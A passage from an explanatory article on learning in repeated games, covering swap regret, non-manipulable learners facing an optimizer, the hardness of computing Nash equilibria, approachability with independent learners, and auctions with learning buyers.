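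Each round thus requires solving one zero-sum game and computing one best response. The same algorithm also improves the known bounds on linear swap regret. With d coordinates, the previous efficient algorithm's bound on total linear swap regret grew at least as fast as d⁴√T, whereas the new bound grows like d√T. For d = 10, this reduces the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given average regret by a factor of about a million, ignoring constants. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order d√T for all convex sets when T is large.

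To get this rate for linear swap regret, the learner first has to rescale its strategy set so that the largest ellipsoid inside it becomes a ball. This can take a lot of computation, which the stated running time doesn't include. The bound on the distance from the menu holds without the rescaling.

The published algorithm records the payoffs the learner faced, not the optimizer's actions. In the fruit game, this would treat the two high-price actions as one, and the seller might still earn 1.25. A buyer that knows the seller's possible actions can record those in Δ instead.

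An extension of the method also covers some non-linear changes of strategy. In the fruit game, the buyer could replace both of its decisions with their product, y_A × y_P, so that it buys only if both were originally decisions to buy. This change would have raised its average from 1/4 to 1/2 in the first history, which no linear change could do.

### When both players learn

If both players of a matrix game have no swap regret, a mediator could bring about the same average outcome by privately recommending actions that neither player would gain by disobeying. In a general polytope game, this can fail for players with no profile swap regret. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* gives a game in which two such players can reach average payoffs that no mediator could bring about. For each player, there is a mediator who could produce these payoffs with recommendations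 that player would follow if the other always obeyed, but no mediator could produce them with recommendations that both would follow. The difference disappears if at least one player just chooses from a list of actions, as the fruit seller does.

### Several learners facing one optimizer

The owner of an online marketplace can change its rules to influence many sellers' pricing algorithms at once. Collina and colleagues study this situation, with the owner as optimizer and the sellers as learners, in their 2026 paper on games with more than two players. The paper assumes that the learners randomize independently, because competitors may not trust each other and regulators often limit what they may share. If the learners shared a secret source of random numbers, they could act as a single learner, and the two-player theory would apply. All the learners see the optimizer's past actions, and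 the optimizer sees their current mixed strategies before it moves.

A group of learners is jointly non-manipulable if the optimizer can't gain, in the long run, by changing its strategy over time instead of playing one fixed mixed strategy. A group can be manipulable even if every learner in it has no swap regret. In the paper's example, two learners and an optimizer each choose 0 or 1. Each learner gets 1 if it matches the optimizer, and the optimizer gets 1 if the learners differ.

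Both learners run Blum and Mansour's no-swap-regret algorithm. They see the same actions and have the same payoffs, so they always choose 1 with the same probability p. Their choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. If the optimizer alternates between 0 and 1, the learners' records stay balanced, p stays close to 1/2, and the optimizer's average payoff is almost 1/2.

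If the optimizer instead tosses a fair coin in every round, the numbers of 0s and 1s drift apart, typically by about 100 after 10,000 rounds. With the example's learning rate of 1/√T, each learner then plays the more frequent action with a probability of about 0.62, and the learners choose different actions only 47 per cent of the time. By a rough calculation, alternating earns the optimizer about 0.014 more per round than tossing a coin. This advantage persists in longer games because the typical difference grows like √T while the learning rate shrinks like 1/√T. A biased coin makes the imbalance larger and doesn't help.

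### A menu built from equilibria

Collina and colleagues design a joint menu for the learners to remove the advantage of changing strategy. Each fixed strategy x of the optimizer defines a game among the learners. In a Nash equilibrium of this game, each learner has an independent mixed strategy, and no learner would gain by changing only its own. Each equilibrium gives a probability distribution q over the learners' joint actions. The menu is the convex hull of all x ⊗ q in which q comes from a Nash equilibrium for x.

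No learner has swap regret at any of these points, because each is already playing a best response to the others. Joint non-manipulability follows because the optimizer's favourite point is always a corner, and the learners' algorithms let the optimizer reach each corner with a fixed strategy.

The main algorithm resembles the response-based method for one learner. The learners again keep a running total Δ of the differences between actual play and points on the menu:

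1. They consider an auxiliary game with their own payoffs and an imaginary optimizer that earns Δ · (x ⊗ q).
2. Each learner computes the same Nash equilibrium of this game, consisting of a strategy x* for the imaginary optimizer and joint probabilities q for the learners.
3. Each learner plays its own part of q, and x* ⊗ q is the menu point for the round.

The learners are in equilibrium given x*, so x* ⊗ q is on the menu. The imaginary optimizer is playing a best response, so no action of the real optimizer can bring a higher value of Δ · (x ⊗ q). The average distance from the menu is therefore at most √(2/T). The learners can run the algorithm without communicating because they know each other's payoffs and use a common rule for choosing among equilibria. (The paper's disclosure statement credits ChatGPT 5.6 with an initial version of the algorithm that contained the key insights.)

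This keeps play near the menu but doesn't guarantee that the optimizer can reach every corner. The learners therefore publish a list of approximate equilibria before the game, each with its own code. During the first T^(2/3) rounds, they count how often the optimizer plays one particular action and use this frequency to identify the equilibrium it has chosen. They then play their parts of that equilibrium for as long as the optimizer's later actions are consistent with its choice, and switch to the main algorithm if they aren't.

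Adding these codes makes the guaranteed bound shrink extremely slowly. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the bound on each learner's average swap regret after T rounds includes a term of about 4/ln T. This term is still about 0.29 after a million rounds, and it takes more than 10^170 rounds to fall below 0.01. Actual regret may be much lower, but the proof doesn't establish a practical rate.

Joint non-manipulability also doesn't necessarily lower the optimizer's payoff. In the matching example, if the optimizer plays 0 and 1 with equal probability, each learner expects 1/2 whatever it does, so one learner always playing 0 and the other always playing 1 is an equilibrium. This point is on the new menu and gives the optimizer 1, twice what it got from the original learners, while the learners still get 1/2 each. The paper defends joint non-manipulability mainly because it makes the optimizer's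 behaviour simple, so the learners don't have to predict the complicated plans of an optimizer whose payoffs they don't know.

### When a learner defects

A learner that follows this protocol should not depend on the other learners following it too. Collina and colleagues therefore add a test that each learner can run using only its own payoffs and the optimizer's actions.

Each learner plays a random action with probability T^(−1/4), or 0.1 in a game of 10,000 rounds, and otherwise follows the protocol. It uses the payoffs it receives to estimate what it would gain by swapping its actions, and calculates what this gain would be if everyone followed the protocol. If the two differ by more than chance can plausibly explain, it switches permanently to a version of Blum and Mansour's algorithm that needs only the learner's own payoffs.

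This ensures that each faithful learner's average swap regret goes to zero whatever the others do, but joint non-manipulability is guaranteed only if all learners follow the protocol. The test doesn't identify the defector and can miss deviations that create no swap regret. If everyone follows the protocol, the probability of a false alarm in 10,000 rounds is at most about 1 in 300 million.

### Why the learners must find equilibria

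Computing a Nash equilibrium in every round can take a very long time, since no known algorithm is efficient for all large games, even with two players. Collina and colleagues prove that no choice of algorithms that guarantees both no regret and joint non-manipulability can avoid this difficulty in general.

Suppose we add an optimizer to any game between two learners, and the optimizer's actions don't affect the learners' payoffs. The optimizer can do nothing and get 0, or it can bet on one learner and one of that learner's actions. The bet pays what the learner would have gained by switching to that action, so the optimizer loses money if the switch would have made the learner worse off. For example, in matching pennies, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If the player who wants a match chooses heads 70 per cent of the time and the other player chooses heads half the time, the other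 player could raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 by always choosing tails. The optimizer therefore bets on that player choosing tails and earns 0.2 on average.

If the optimizer always makes the best bet, its payoff in each round is the largest amount that either learner could gain by deviating, which is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. A fixed strategy earns the optimizer nothing in the long run against no-regret learners, because no single action would have improved either learner's average payoff. If the learners are also jointly non-manipulable, always making the best bet can't earn the optimizer anything in the long run either, so most rounds must be close to a Nash equilibrium.

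This gives a way to compute equilibria by running the learners until the optimizer's average payoff is at most ε, then picking a round at random. With probability at least 1/2, neither learner could gain more than 2ε by deviating in that round. Repeating the procedure makes failure as unlikely as desired. If the learners' algorithms always ran in polynomial time and needed only polynomially many rounds, this procedure would solve a problem that computer scientists widely believe has no efficient solution. (Formally, the complexity class PPAD would be contained in FBPP.) The result applies to algorithms that must work in every game. It doesn't rule out fast algorithms for special games, and computing an equilibrium may be easy in small games.

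### Blackwell's conditions with several learners

A single learner has a suitable reply to every x exactly when it has a safe strategy for every halfspace that contains the target. This equivalence depends on the minimax theorem, which requires that any mixture of two available strategies is also available. Independent learners can't always mix their joint strategies. For example, they can both play 0 or both play 1, but they can't toss a shared secret coin to choose between the two.

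Collina and colleagues prove that the halfspace condition still determines which closed, bounded convex sets the learners can approach. For every halfspace containing the set, the learners must have independent strategies that keep the expected outcome in that halfspace, whatever the optimizer does. Two examples show that having a suitable reply to every x is neither necessary nor sufficient.

In one example, two learners want to both play 0 in half of the rounds and both play 1 in the other half. They can achieve this by alternating. But no independent mixed strategies produce this distribution in a single round, so the learners have no suitable reply to any x.

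In the other example, the optimizer and both learners each choose 0 or 1, and the learners want all three to match at least half the time. If they knew the optimizer's mixed strategy, both could play its more likely action and succeed. But suppose they play 0 independently with probabilities p and r, and the optimizer sees these probabilities before it moves. The optimizer can choose whichever action makes a match less likely, which holds the chance of a match to

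min{pr, (1 − p)(1 − r)} ≤ 1/4.

No learning algorithm can raise the long-run average above 1/4 against this optimizer. If the learners shared a secret coin, they could always play the same action as each other and match the optimizer half the time.

### Auctions with several learning buyers

Auctions are more favourable to the learners because the optimizer's aim is known and the game has a special structure. In a repeated single-item auction, the buyers are non-manipulable if the seller can't earn more in the long run than by running Roger Myerson's revenue-maximizing auction in every round. For two buyers whose values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 1/2, which earns the seller an average of 5/12 (about 0.42) per round.

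Mean-based buyers do much worse. Linda Cai and colleagues showed in 2023 that the seller can take nearly all the gains from trade if the buyers' values come independently from the same distribution. With the two buyers in the example, the higher value averages 2/3, so the seller can earn almost that much per round.

According to Collina and colleagues' summary of later research, Kumar, Schneider and Sivan found an efficient defence against manipulation for buyers in first-price auctions in 2024. Each buyer represents its strategy as a bid for each quantile of its value distribution, such as the value that exceeds 70 per cent of possible values. After each round, it adjusts these bids by online gradient descent, taking a small step in the direction that would have increased its payoff. This gives the buyer low regret and prevents manipulation.

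In 2026, Zhao and, separately, Yang Cai and colleagues extended the result from gradient descent to a class of algorithms. The buyer still chooses bids by quantile, but it can use any algorithm with vanishing linearized regret, which is regret calculated using a linear approximation of each round's payoff function. These buyers don't have to compute Nash equilibria. Their protection depends on the rules of single-item auctions and on the seller wanting revenue, so it doesn't extend to a marketplace owner with unknown aims.
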